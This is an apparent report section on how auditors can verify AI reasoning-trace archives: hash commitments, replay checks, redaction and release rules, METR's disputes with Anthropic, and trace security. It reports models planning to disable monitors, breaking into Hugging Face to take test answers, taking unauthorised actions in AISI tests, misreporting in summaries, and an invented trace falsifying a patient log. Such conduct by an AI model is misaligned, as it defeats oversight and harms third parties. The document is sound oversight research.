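Auditors should choose their own samples, but only after the company has fixed the list of traces. If the company learns which traces the auditors want before then, it can edit them or leave them off. Once the list is fixed, auditors can draw from it at random and add any traces they have a particular reason to read.

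A company can use hashes to lock the list of traces without showing anyone the text. When a model finishes a trace, the logging system computes the trace's hash. At the end of the day, the system combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. Together, the hashes form a Merkle tree. The company sends the root and the number of traces to the auditor, or publishes them. Nobody can work back from the root to the text, and the company can't change or remove a trace afterwards without producing a different root.

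Suppose a company's coding model produces 10,000 traces in March, and the company sends an auditor a root and a count every night. In June the auditor asks for all the traces. The company finds 50 in which the model planned to disable a monitor, removes them and hands over the other 9,950.

Without the nightly commitments, the auditor would probably notice nothing. If they treated the 9,950 clean traces as a random sample of the model's work, they would report with 95% confidence that such plans appear in less than about 0.03% of its traces (3/9,950). The true rate in March was 0.5% (50/10,000), more than 16 times as high.

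With the commitments, the auditor adds up the nightly counts, gets 10,000 and sees that 50 traces are missing. They then rebuild each day's root to find the days with gaps, where the roots don't match. If the company substituted 50 harmless traces for the missing ones, the hashes would be wrong. The company therefore has to produce the missing traces or explain why it can't.

The check still works if the auditor can't take the whole archive. They can draw positions at random and ask for the trace at each one, along with the roughly nine other hashes that connect it to that day's root. A draw of 100 positions has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the 50 removed traces, and a draw of 600 about a 95% chance. An auditor who suspects a small omission should therefore insist on the full count instead of a modest sample.

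Some gaps will have innocent explanations. For example, the company may have been obliged to delete a customer's data at the customer's request. The logging system should record each deletion, and the reason for it, when it happens. Fifty deletions on the day after the auditor's request look more suspicious than 50 spread over three months.

### What a commitment cannot catch

A commitment covers only what reached the logging system. If an engineer runs the model on a machine that keeps no logs, those traces will be missing even though the count is correct. The company could also edit a trace before hashing it, so the system should compute the hash as soon as the model finishes writing, before staff can intervene. A company could also give different roots to different auditors, unless it publishes the roots or the auditors compare the ones they received.

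A hash does not show that a record is true. A commitment would have preserved the faked log entries from the Hugging Face attack exactly as the agents wrote them.

An enclave could close the gap between writing a trace and logging it. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the model itself runs in an enclave, and each reply comes with an attestation that ties it to the prompt and the model's hash. A company that ran its internal agents this way could sign every trace as the model produced it. But the company would have to move everyday systems into enclaves, a far larger job than one audit, so the approach makes most sense for its riskiest internal work.

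### Re-running prompts

An auditor can also test a stored trace by regenerating it with the same model. Models usually pick each token at random from the likely options, so two runs on the same prompt normally differ. But computers generate these random picks from a starting number called a seed. If the company has kept the seed, the same model should produce the same trace from the same prompt.

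Under controlled conditions, this can work exactly. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that every output matched in 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of Nvidia chip. Between two types of chip, the model's scores for possible next tokens differed by about one ten-millionth. Such a difference is usually harmless, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the output may then differ.

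Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, deal with this by running a trusted copy of the model on the recorded text with the original seed and comparing each recorded token with the copy's prediction. If the record is genuine, almost all the tokens should match. The method could identify a secretly compressed model from 300 tokens with almost no errors. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) works out how much variation to expect from a legitimate run with a fixed seed, which helps a checker decide when a mismatch is suspicious.

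An edited trace should fail this kind of test. If someone cut the words "They probably won't check" from the leap-year trace, the copy would predict different words where the cut was made, and the random draws would probably be misaligned with the rest of the text. A single short edit near the end would leave fewer mismatches and be harder to distinguish from noise.

The auditor can do this only if the company has kept the trace, the seed, the software settings, the full prompt and everything the model received from its tools, such as search results. The company must also have kept the model, which OpenAI had not done for the main model in the Hugging Face attack. A company that promises auditors stored traces should keep the model that produced them for as long as it keeps the traces. The auditor also has to know that the trusted copy is the right model, which an attestation can show.

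### Comparing counts with other records

An auditor can check the archive against records of the models' reasoning that companies create for other purposes. Bills are particularly useful because they show how many reasoning tokens a customer paid for. If a bill shows 12,000 reasoning tokens for a request and the stored trace has 9,000, the company has overcharged the customer, withheld text from the auditor, or both.

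Researchers have mostly studied overcharging for hidden tokens. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a provider commit to its hidden tokens in a Merkle tree, so that an auditor can check the token count without reading the text. A provider could still pad the trace with junk and commit to that, so the auditor also receives embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of text. A small neural network uses them to assess whether the hidden reasoning is relevant to the answer. In experiments, the system detected up to 94.7% of attempts to inflate the count, but 40.1% when only 10% of the tokens were fake.

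That weakness would matter more in a safety audit. A company that wanted to hide one damning sentence would change far less than 10% of a long trace, and its replacement text would be on topic. The summary in the leap-year example would probably pass a relevance test, because it describes the right task and omits only the deception. The hash tree is the more useful part of the design for auditors, provided the company builds it before anyone has a reason to edit the text.

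Without the company's cooperation, an outsider can only make estimates about hidden reasoning. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) presents a method for predicting its length from the prompt and the answer. Such estimates might show that a company's traces are consistently too short, but they couldn't identify a missing paragraph.

Nobody outside the company gets a bill for its internal use of a model, where some of the most worrying behaviour has occurred. For internal use, the auditor can compare the archive with server logs or with records of how much computing time each team used. These records also belong to the company, but different teams and systems usually keep them, so someone hiding a trace would have to alter all of them consistently. An auditor needs near-employee access (tier 5) to find out how hard that would be.

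## Checking what auditors may take out and publish

Before an auditor can take a finding about a set of traces out of the secure environment, someone has to read it, because it may contain a customer's name or a training method that rivals would like to copy. That reader has a lot of influence over what the public learns. Statistical offices have decades of practice at checking material before release, but they developed most of their rules for numbers about people and firms.

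### How statisticians check a table

Suppose a researcher in a secure data room counts the residents of a small town by whether they have had treatment for addiction.

| Treatment for addiction | Residents |
|---|---|
| Never | 412 |
| In the past | 37 |
| Now | 3 |
| Total | 452 |

Offices usually set a minimum cell count, often 10, and won't publish a number below it. The count of 3 is too low. Neighbours in a small town might work out who the three people are. If the researcher also published their average income, that figure would describe only those three people.

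If a checker deletes only the 3 and releases the rest, any reader can work out the missing number, because 452 − 412 − 37 = 3. Statisticians call this disclosure by subtraction, or differencing. To prevent it, the checker has to remove or blur at least one other number too.

| Fix | What readers see | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a second count | 412, two blanks, total 452 | Readers lose the 37, and can still work out that the blanks add up to 40 |
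| Merge two categories | 412 never treated, 40 treated at some time | Readers can't tell past treatment from current treatment |
| Round to the nearest 10 | 410, 40, 0, total 450 | The town appears to have nobody in treatment |
| Leave out the total | 412, 37, one blank | Fails if the total appears anywhere else |

Subtracting one release from another can also expose a person's data. Suppose the researcher publishes the merged table in March, and in June publishes the same table for residents under 90, with counts of 412 and 39. Each table passes the check on its own, but comparing them reveals that the town's only resident aged 90 or over has had treatment for addiction. The Census Bureau keeps a running total of each project's releases, which helps its staff catch this.

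For sums of money, a checker also needs a dominance rule, because one large firm can account for most of a total. Suppose 12 firms in an industry have combined sales of £100 million. The largest sells £70 million, the next £24 million and the other ten £6 million between them. Twelve firms is above the minimum count, but the second firm can subtract its own £24 million and conclude that the largest sells at most £76 million, which is within 9% of the true figure. One common rule blocks a total if the two largest firms account for more than 90% of it, and here they account for 94%. Another, the p% rule, blocks it if the second-largest firm could estimate the largest firm's figure to within a set percentage, such as 10%.

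Some secure environments have two people check every output independently, since a tired checker can easily miss a figure that someone could work out by subtraction. Software can now do part of the checking. SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs), an open-source British project, applies an office's limits as the researcher produces each table. It marks outputs that pass, fail or need review, and the researcher can write a case for an exception. A member of staff then makes the final decision. Exceptions are useful because a small count can be harmless, such as a count of three hospital closures that the local newspaper has already reported.

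### Why a count of three is different in an audit

Now suppose the 452 are traces that an automated reader has flagged in a coding model's internal work. The auditor's staff decide that 412 are harmless and 37 are unclear, and that in 3 the model switched off a monitor. A checker who applied the census rule would hide the 3, which would remove the audit's most important finding without protecting anyone's privacy.

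Minimum counts are still useful when traces come from customers. "Three traces from a hospital in Leeds" could identify the hospital and perhaps a patient, so tables that break results down by customer, place or language should follow the statistical rules. For most other findings, the risk comes from the wording, and a checker has to judge what an informed reader could learn from it. The sentences below are invented.

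| Sentence in a trace | What it gives away | What the auditor could publish instead |
|---|---|---|
| They probably won't check. | Nothing about the company | The sentence as it stands |
| The grader opens one file in five, so a stub should still get full marks. | How the company scores the model's attempts in training | The model expected the grader to miss its shortcut |
| Larch-2's notes say the scanner skips this folder. | The name of an unreleased model and a hole in the company's security | The model used another model's notes to avoid a security scanner |
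| Mrs Okafor needs the loan letter before Friday's hearing. | A customer's private affairs | The user had an urgent deadline |

The paraphrases keep the findings but are weaker evidence than quotations, because readers have to trust the auditor's reading of words they can't see. So a checker should replace only as many words as needed to solve the problem. Cutting the number from the grader sentence, for example, might be enough.

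Subtraction can also recover words removed from a text. If a report blanks out a model's name but dates the trace to a week when staff were using only one new model, readers can work out the name. Two auditors who quote the same trace with different words removed may together publish the whole passage.

An audit also produces things other than quotations, and each can leak in its own way.

| Output | What it could reveal | A safer form |
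|---|---|---|
| Rates | How a behaviour changed from one stage of training to the next, or how heavily a customer uses the model | One rate for the whole period, or a range |
| Charts | Dates of training runs, or a point for a model that the company hasn't announced; some chart files also contain the data behind them | A flat image with fewer points and no dates |
| Quoted passages | Scoring rules, internal tools, users' details | A shorter quotation, with a paraphrase of the rest |
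| Descriptions of methods | What the company's monitor looks for, and so how to evade it | A general account in public and the full one for other auditors |
| Prompts that reproduce a behaviour | A working attack on a model that people are using, or an ability of an unreleased one | The prompt in full once the auditor has tested a fix |

Descriptions of methods are hard to restrict because other researchers need them to judge the work. Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, reports in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the investigators published an appendix on their methodology but not their code or the prompts they gave to their AI readers. Outsiders could therefore follow the investigators' reasoning but couldn't repeat the search exactly.

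An auditor might also want to take out an automated reader they trained on the traces. Such a program can memorise passages from its training data, so it should stay inside unless someone has tested whether it repeats them.

### A release procedure for traces

The steps below adapt the statistical procedure to an audit of traces. No company has adopted them as a set.

1. Before the auditor reads anything, the company lists what it wants to protect. "Training methods" is too broad for this list, because it would cover almost any sentence about why a model misbehaves. "The rules that decide which attempts the grader opens" is specific enough for a checker to apply. The list can stay confidential.
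2. The auditor submits each output with a note of the finding it supports and the traces it came from. If a quotation is there only for colour, the auditor should drop it.
3. Software looks for names on the company's list, personal details and overlaps with earlier releases. It also keeps a running count of quoted words. It can't recognise a trade secret phrased in an unexpected way, so a clean result doesn't settle the matter.
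4. Two people read the output separately. One should know enough about training to see what a rival could infer, and will often work for the company. The other should not. Each marks every passage for release, change or refusal, and gives a reason from the list.
5. Where either objects, the auditor proposes a substitute, such as a paraphrase or a range. The checkers may reject it as still too revealing, but can't object that it makes the company look bad.
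6. The auditor publishes the result with a note of what is missing, and the host keeps the original and every decision in case someone disputes them later.

If two checkers each spend 15 minutes on each of twenty excerpts, they need ten hours in total. Checking code and tables would add to that time.

Step 4 is the hardest to carry over from statistics because a company's checker may not be impartial. An output checker at a census office has no stake in whether wages rose or fell, but a company's checker knows the colleagues who trained the model and may sincerely believe that an embarrassing sentence is also secret.

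### How much quoted text helps a competitor

Companies hide traces partly to prevent distillation, and an early study suggests that distillation can require surprisingly little text. In *s1* (January 2025), Muennighoff and colleagues started with 59,000 questions and chose 1,000 that were difficult and varied, each with a reasoning trace from a Google model. Training an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia chips. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition maths. Training on all 59,000 examples was not much better.

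Later work used both fewer and more examples. Du and colleagues (July 2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, trained a model of similar size on 20 long traces, and it outperformed a much larger model built for maths. Guha and colleagues (June 2025), in *OpenThoughts*, used up to 1.2 million examples to get the best results they could from a small model.

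These findings are compatible if a few traces mainly teach a model to use abilities it already has. The model learns to write at length, check its steps and backtrack from mistakes, while its knowledge of mathematics comes from earlier training. Adding new ability takes far more data. A competitor in late 2026 can download open-weight models that already reason at length, so a small set of traces probably helps much less than it did in early 2025.

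An auditor's quotations are far shorter than the s1 traces, which came to about 4.7 million tokens, or roughly 3.5 million words. The table compares that with twenty excerpts of 50 words each, or 1,000 words in total, which is a generous number for a public report.

| Text | Approximate words | Compared with the twenty excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty 50-word excerpts | 1,000 | 1 |
| Twenty complete traces of average s1 length | 70,000 | 70 times |
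| All 1,000 s1 traces | 3.5 million | 3,500 times |
| One billion tokens, when US agencies allege that Chinese companies took billions | 750 million | 750,000 times |

Auditors could publish twenty excerpts from each of a hundred audits and still release less than 3% as much text as s1 contains. The excerpts would also be less useful for distillation than their total length suggests, because a distiller wants whole traces that lead from a question to an answer. Auditors choose fragments that show a model misbehaving, and few rivals want to train their models to misbehave.

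After Du and colleagues' result, releasing twenty complete traces calls for more caution than quoting excerpts, especially if the model reasons in a way no open model does. A sensible rule would let auditors quote freely up to a few thousand words in total, and require a specific reason before they take out a complete trace.

Word limits don't protect trade secrets, though. The invented sentence about the grader has only 15 words, and a competitor could learn something about the company's training just by reading it. So a company that objects to a short quotation should have to identify the secret in it, since the risk of helping distillation is a poor reason to remove 50 words.

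### What METR had to leave out

Most public evidence on how companies check what auditors publish comes from METR, which usually states what rights the company had and whether it used them. When someone asked on the forum LessWrong whether METR's public report on GPT-5 contained everything in the original, Lucas Sato of METR replied that it did not. He said METR had removed details and wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI, and that none of this affected the conclusions or the tone.

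Sato doesn't explain why the trace extracts were removed. Longer extracts are more likely to contain a secret, but these would have been of little use for distillation unless they ran to many pages, and they would have let readers judge whether METR had understood the model's odd phrasing.

Other reviews lost little or nothing to redaction. For its early 2026 report on rogue deployments, METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies, which could then approve non-public evidence for release, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. In October 2026 Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of its risk report or to cut any part of the review. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes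 settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic cut nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. But the review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report.

Two weeks later METR published the assessment from which Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence. METR had spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using about 15 staff interviews and extensive internal data. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the withheld items, which appear below beside the closest findings METR could publish.

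| Subject | METR could publish | METR could not describe |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement | Scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before | Key intermediate measures |
| Causes | Faster growth in training compute was not the cause; AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration | Estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning gains from better methods |
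| Possible obstacles | METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration | Details of the bottlenecks it examined |
| What comes next | Staff saw "signs of life" of AI making major contributions to training without human help | Details of forecasts |

None of the withheld evidence on this list is a reasoning trace, but a company would have similar reasons to remove a trace that discussed its training methods.

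The redactions mattered because the published evidence is weak on its own. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark estimate is 1.9, but it ranges from 1.1, which would mean almost no change, to 2.9 depending on the analysis. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. A reader who accepts 2 over 1.1 is therefore relying largely on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR to be implying that its hidden case is stronger than its public one.

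Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

The reason is partly about safety. Anthropic's chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down, and publishing ways to speed up progress would work against that. But almost any good evidence about why a company is improving quickly could help others do the same, so this reason could be used to withhold almost all of it. Anthropic also had a lot of money at stake, since it was about to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Nothing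 suggests that it removed evidence to please investors, but readers can't rule that out, because the gap would look the same either way.

Anthropic's public and private reports show how much a published version can leave out without being false. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Like the trace summary in the leap-year example, the public sentence was defensible but left out what a careful reader most needed. METR, which had access to the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)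 that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Saying what is missing

The least burdensome remedy is to let the auditor disclose that the company removed something and whether the conclusions depend on it. METR was allowed to do this in November. Otherwise, readers would have seen a less detailed report and might have thought METR had little evidence. It is hard to justify refusing this permission, since a sentence such as "we can't describe two of our four main measures" gives a rival almost no useful information.

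The right has limits. METR wrote that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what they concealed. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and according to Brinsa, METR's team wasn't unanimous. When evidence is that ambiguous, readers who are told "our conclusion depends on redacted material" learn where the gap is but not whether they would have reached the same conclusion. A second auditor with the same access could help by publishing its own estimate, ideally before seeing the first auditor's.

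Disclosure can also be risky for the auditor. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An agreement could require a standard statement about redactions in every report, so that neither the auditor nor the company decides whether to include one.

### Giving someone the full report

A company could also send the unredacted report to a person or body with power over the company. If that body is a committee of the company's own board, as in OpenAI's pilot with Transluce, it's hard to see why any company would refuse. But directors owe duties to the company, and they can't reassure an outsider who already distrusts it.

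A regulator is more independent and can legally bind its officials to secrecy. According to an AI-written summary on PulseAugur, METR has itself proposed tiered disclosure, in which companies share sensitive information with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR also saw a risk of discouraging developers from looking for dangers they would then have to report, according to the same summary. No regulator in the United States has a right to such a report, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

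Cotra, who works at METR, gives a good reason not to rely only on a confidential copy for a regulator. Knowledge about losing control of AI, Cotra argues, is too immature for anyone to just verify a company's claims, so outside scientists need to see the evidence so that they can disagree with the auditor's judgement. Publication also lets them tell a good auditor from one who is too friendly to the company, and companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly through public documents. An official who reads the full report in private provides none of these benefits. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, so the two positions differ mostly over how hard to push for publishing redacted material. A regulator's confidential copy is a useful backstop, but companies shouldn't use it as an excuse to publish less.

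### A neutral checker, deadlines and appeals

Someone other than the company could decide what counts as a secret. METR's reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports are a partial precedent. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report on sabotage, and METR's review discussed the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) did so again for Claude Opus 4.6. A neutral checker would review the redactions in an auditor's report in the same way, and would have the power to restore a passage.

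The checker would also have to look at material left out of the draft entirely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions five passages that Anthropic had redacted from its public report and a separate non-public supplement with results of internal monitoring and an internal review. A checker who counted only the redactions would miss the supplement.

In the November case, a neutral checker might have asked whether a range could replace an exact estimate of algorithmic progress. A rival would gain little from learning that Anthropic's methods are improving "somewhat faster than before", and far more from learning which change was responsible. Anthropic might reply that competitors could infer even from the range that a certain line of research is productive. That's a fair objection, and the checker would need to know the field well to weigh it. Most people with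 that knowledge are current or former employees of these companies, and many presumably own shares in them. It would be easier to assemble a small standing panel whose members disclose their interests than to find one ideal checker.

Redactions can also become unnecessary over time. The United States opens individual census returns after 72 years, when most of the adults in them have died. Secrets about training lose their value much sooner, so a contract could require the company to review each redaction after a year and release the passage unless it can still name the harm that publishing it would cause.

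Deadlines for the first check can be short. METR's team finished at Anthropic on 29 October and published on 5 November, so the final stage of the review took a week at most, though some of it may have happened earlier. Ten working days would be reasonable for a long report. If the company misses the deadline, the auditor should be free to publish passages that are only commercially sensitive. Customers' details and dangerous instructions should not be released until someone has checked them, because the people they could harm didn't cause the delay.

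An appeal needs its own deadline, or a company could use it to delay publication until the findings are no longer news. While the neutral checker considers a disputed passage, the auditor should publish everything else on time and mark the gap. If the checker rules for the auditor, the auditor should add the missing words to the public report, with the date and the company's reason for removing them.

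## Security risks of letting more people and systems hold traces

Output checking protects traces only from people who ask before they take something out. It doesn't stop a thief or a careless employee who copies a folder to the wrong laptop. Each extra person or computer that holds traces adds another place where they can be stolen or mishandled, so security is one of the most natural reasons for a company to deny auditors access to traces.

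### What an attacker could gain

| Material in traces | What someone could do with it | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Long, successful reasoning | Train a rival model | Competitors |
| Work by unreleased models | Learn what a company can do before it announces it, or exploit software flaws the model has found | Competitors, hackers, intelligence services |
| Dangerous instructions that the model left out of its answer | Follow them | Criminals |
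| Users' passwords and access keys | Log in as the user | Hackers |
| Users' personal details | Commit fraud or blackmail | Criminals |

The attack on Hugging Face shows how valuable an unreleased model's work could be to a hacker. OpenAI's models exploited a flaw in another firm's software that the firm didn't know about, and OpenAI was still working with the firm on a fix when it described the incident. Anyone who read the models' reasoning at that point would probably have had the outline of a working attack.

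Outsiders might break in to steal traces, but people with permission to read them could also leak them. Approved researchers accidentally put UK Biobank's data on GitHub, and an auditor's staff could make the same mistake. Company insiders could also steal traces deliberately, and they know best which ones are worth taking.

The model under test could also be a security threat, though a less familiar one. According to OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, its models broke into Hugging Face's systems and took the solutions to the test they were being given. A model that could reach an auditor's files might similarly find out which behaviours the auditor was looking for.

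### The recovery of encrypted traces in August 2026

Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues reported in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (August 2026) that they had recovered readable text from the encrypted traces that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google send customers through their APIs.

The researchers had no originals to compare with the recovered text, so they checked its length against the number of reasoning tokens the company reported. On 120 programming problems per model, the typical recovered trace matched the reported length, and at least 82% of traces were within 5% of it. The researchers estimated that recovering 10,000 traces, ten times as many as the s1 researchers used to train their model, would cost about $720.

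Other people's traces were also exposed, because programmers often publish logs of their sessions with AI agents, and these logs can include the encrypted reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 public sessions and found sensitive information in the reasoning of 4.9% of them. They recovered 704 private items from genuine users' sessions, including 62 API keys (which let software log in to a service) and 33 passwords.

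Of those 704 items, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Some users may have removed them before publishing, unable to see that the encrypted text still contained them. Requests to clean up a session were a common cause, because the model would list the secrets in its hidden reasoning before deleting them.

The recovered text also gave outsiders a rare chance to compare summaries with traces. Given a competition maths problem, Claude Opus 4.8 began its reasoning by recalling that the problem was a known one and stating the answer, but the summary described it working through the geometry.

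In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Green (2026) describes warning OpenAI and Anthropic earlier about weaknesses in their handling of encrypted reasoning, though Green had not managed to extract the secrets inside. OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce the findings. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might change its advice to developers. Panfilov and colleagues got a much quicker response. They say all the companies acknowledged their report, and the attack stopped working after the companies tightened their checks on encrypted reasoning.

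The fix can't retrieve text that someone has already copied, and more attacks may follow. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (September 2026) also reports extracting hidden reasoning from frontier models. Panfilov and colleagues argue that encrypted traces can never be more than "semi-hidden", because the model has to read them. Auditors' files have a similar weakness, since an encrypted archive is only as safe as the accounts and programs that can open it. A company therefore shouldn't rely on encryption alone, or let its auditors do so.

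A rival may not need the real traces to copy a model's reasoning ability. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a model to write plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a summary. They used it to reconstruct reasoning for GPT-5.4 mini, then trained a small open-weight model on the reconstructed traces. That model solved 52.4% of a standard set of maths problems, compared with 16.4% when they trained it on the summaries and answers alone. The experiments used small models, and a frontier developer might gain more from the real traces.

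Distillers can use reconstructed reasoning, but it is useless to auditors, who need to know what the model actually wrote. Hiding traces therefore hampers auditors more than it hampers distillers. It also failed to keep the traces secret, since until the fixes a resourceful customer could read text that auditors had to sign a contract to see.

### Personal data and privacy law

A trace from a hospital's AI assistant can contain a patient's diagnosis, which makes it a health record. Models may repeat such details in their reasoning even when they leave them out of the answer. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) gave open-weight models invented records in settings such as a hospital portal and a tax office. The instructions allowed the models to disclose personal data only to the person it concerned. Protected details appeared in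 the reasoning but not the answer in 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference.

Most of the requests were attempts to extract the records, so the records probably appear less often in ordinary use. But one model repeated protected records in up to 32% of its replies to questions unrelated to personal data. An auditor therefore can't avoid private information just by choosing harmless topics.

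Privacy law applies to personal details in traces. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers any information about an identifiable person and gives health data extra protection. A company needs a legal basis for showing such data to an auditor, must share no more than the audit requires, and can't keep the data indefinitely. These duties still apply if the company replaces names with codes but can match the codes to people.

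UK Biobank's volunteers agreed to take part in research, but a patient whose details a receptionist typed into an assistant did not, and may not know that the trace exists. The law doesn't rule out an audit, just as it doesn't stop inspectors from reading hospital files, but the company and the auditor have to justify the traces they use.

Removing personal details from traces before sharing them may also remove evidence. Suppose a hospital's scheduling model writes this trace: "Two patients booked for Tuesday at 10. Dana Reyes, 71, schizophrenia, complained about us twice last year. Bump her and log it as the doctor being away."

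| What staff remove | What the auditor can still find out | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| The name, replaced by a code | The model moved a patient who had complained, and falsified the log | Almost nothing, but someone who knows the clinic may recognise the patient |
| Everything about the patient | The model moved someone and falsified the log | Any sign that it chose the patient because of the illness, age or complaints |
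| The whole trace | Nothing | The finding |

Using the same code for a person throughout the archive is usually the best compromise, because it lets the auditor see whether the model keeps moving the same patient. Automatic filters will still miss some details. Otroshi Shahreza found that most of the models reasoned in English and sometimes translated German, French or Italian records, so a filter that matches only the original words could miss the translated details. A bare "yes" can also reveal a diagnosis if the question named the patient.

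Removing personal data from a trace changes its hash, and a dishonest company could cut a damning sentence by claiming it was personal data. The company should therefore hash the original before anyone edits it. A neutral host could then compare a random sample of edited traces with the originals, so only a few people would need to see the private details.

### Incidents in third-party testing

In July 2026, models went beyond their permitted limits in tests run by two outside organisations. An auditor's AI tools could leak traces through the same kinds of security gap, although neither incident involved stolen traces.

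OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) describes a break-in during tests run by Irregular, a security testing firm. Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The name of an invented target happened to match that of a real website, and a model broke into the real site, apparently believing it was part of the exercise. Irregular paused the tests and added safeguards.

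In its *Incident Report* (2026), the UK's AISI said that agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had allowed the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI blamed several weaknesses in its own test. It hadn't told the agents to limit their use of the internet, and errors in some task instructions made it appear that the agents could succeed only by going beyond the task's limits. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff contained the incident within about an hour. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent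 actions* reports that Anthropic pointed out that the conditions were unlike those of its products and that no model had escaped from a secure environment.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reported on 1 October that AISI had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluations.

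On 4 August, OpenAI announced a review of its approach to outside testing. The review would cover how it identifies high-risk tests, agrees their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring, when to stop a test, and how to report an incident. These subjects are sensible, but the announcement set no specific rules. Banning all risky tests would defeat the purpose of testing. In September, Constantin reported that OpenAI wanted assessors to run authorised tests under realistic operating conditions, including tests of how agents interact with access controls and isolated environments.

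OpenAI described the environment from which its models attacked Hugging Face as "highly isolated", with a connection only for installing software packages through an internal service. The models exploited a flaw in that service. A machine that holds traces should therefore have no outside connection while an AI reader is running, not even for software updates. The auditor should also test live models on machines that don't store traces.

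### Controls and what they cost the audit

| Risk | Control | Cost to the audit |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor's employee copies or loses traces | A smaller team | Slower work: 430 hours of checking takes six people under two weeks, but two people more than five |
| Hackers get in, or an AI reader sends text out | No network connection | The auditor has to install every tool and model beforehand, and can't look anything up |
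| A reader browses or copies far more than the audit needs | A log of every search and every file opened | The company may learn what the auditor suspects, unless someone neutral keeps the log |
| Text leaks and nobody knows who leaked it | Planted markers that differ between readers | Some of the evidence is fake or altered |
| Old copies pile up | Deletion dates | Nobody can recheck the work later |
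| The auditor's own systems are weak | A minimum security standard | Small organisations may not be able to afford it |
| Traces contain working passwords | Software masks them, and the company tells users to change them | Very little |
| Traces contain dangerous instructions | A separate store that needs extra approval | The auditor may miss misbehaviour in those traces |

A company can plant markers in an archive so that a leaked copy can be matched to the reader who received it. If it picks ten harmless phrases and writes two versions of each, it can make 2^10, or 1,024, different copies. But a leaked paragraph may contain only one of the phrases, and a paraphrase may contain none. Altering real traces also breaks the hash check.

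Adding a few invented traces to each reader's copy avoids that problem, provided the company leaves them out of the committed list. But the company could then dismiss a damning trace as one of its fakes, so it should give a neutral host the list of fakes before the audit begins.

Deciding when to delete traces is harder, because people may need them for later checks. Panfilov and colleagues worked in an isolated environment and deleted the secrets they recovered as soon as software had classified and counted them. This was the right way to treat strangers' passwords, but nobody can now check the count against the original secrets. AISI needed its transcripts for longer. Its staff searched the full set of runs to find the 19 actions, then began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour they might have missed, which they couldn't have done if AISI had deleted its records at the end of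 every test.

An auditor could delete its copies once the deadline for disputing its report has passed, while the company keeps the originals for longer. The auditor would keep the hashes so it could later check whether the company had changed the originals. Traces with personal details may need to be deleted sooner.

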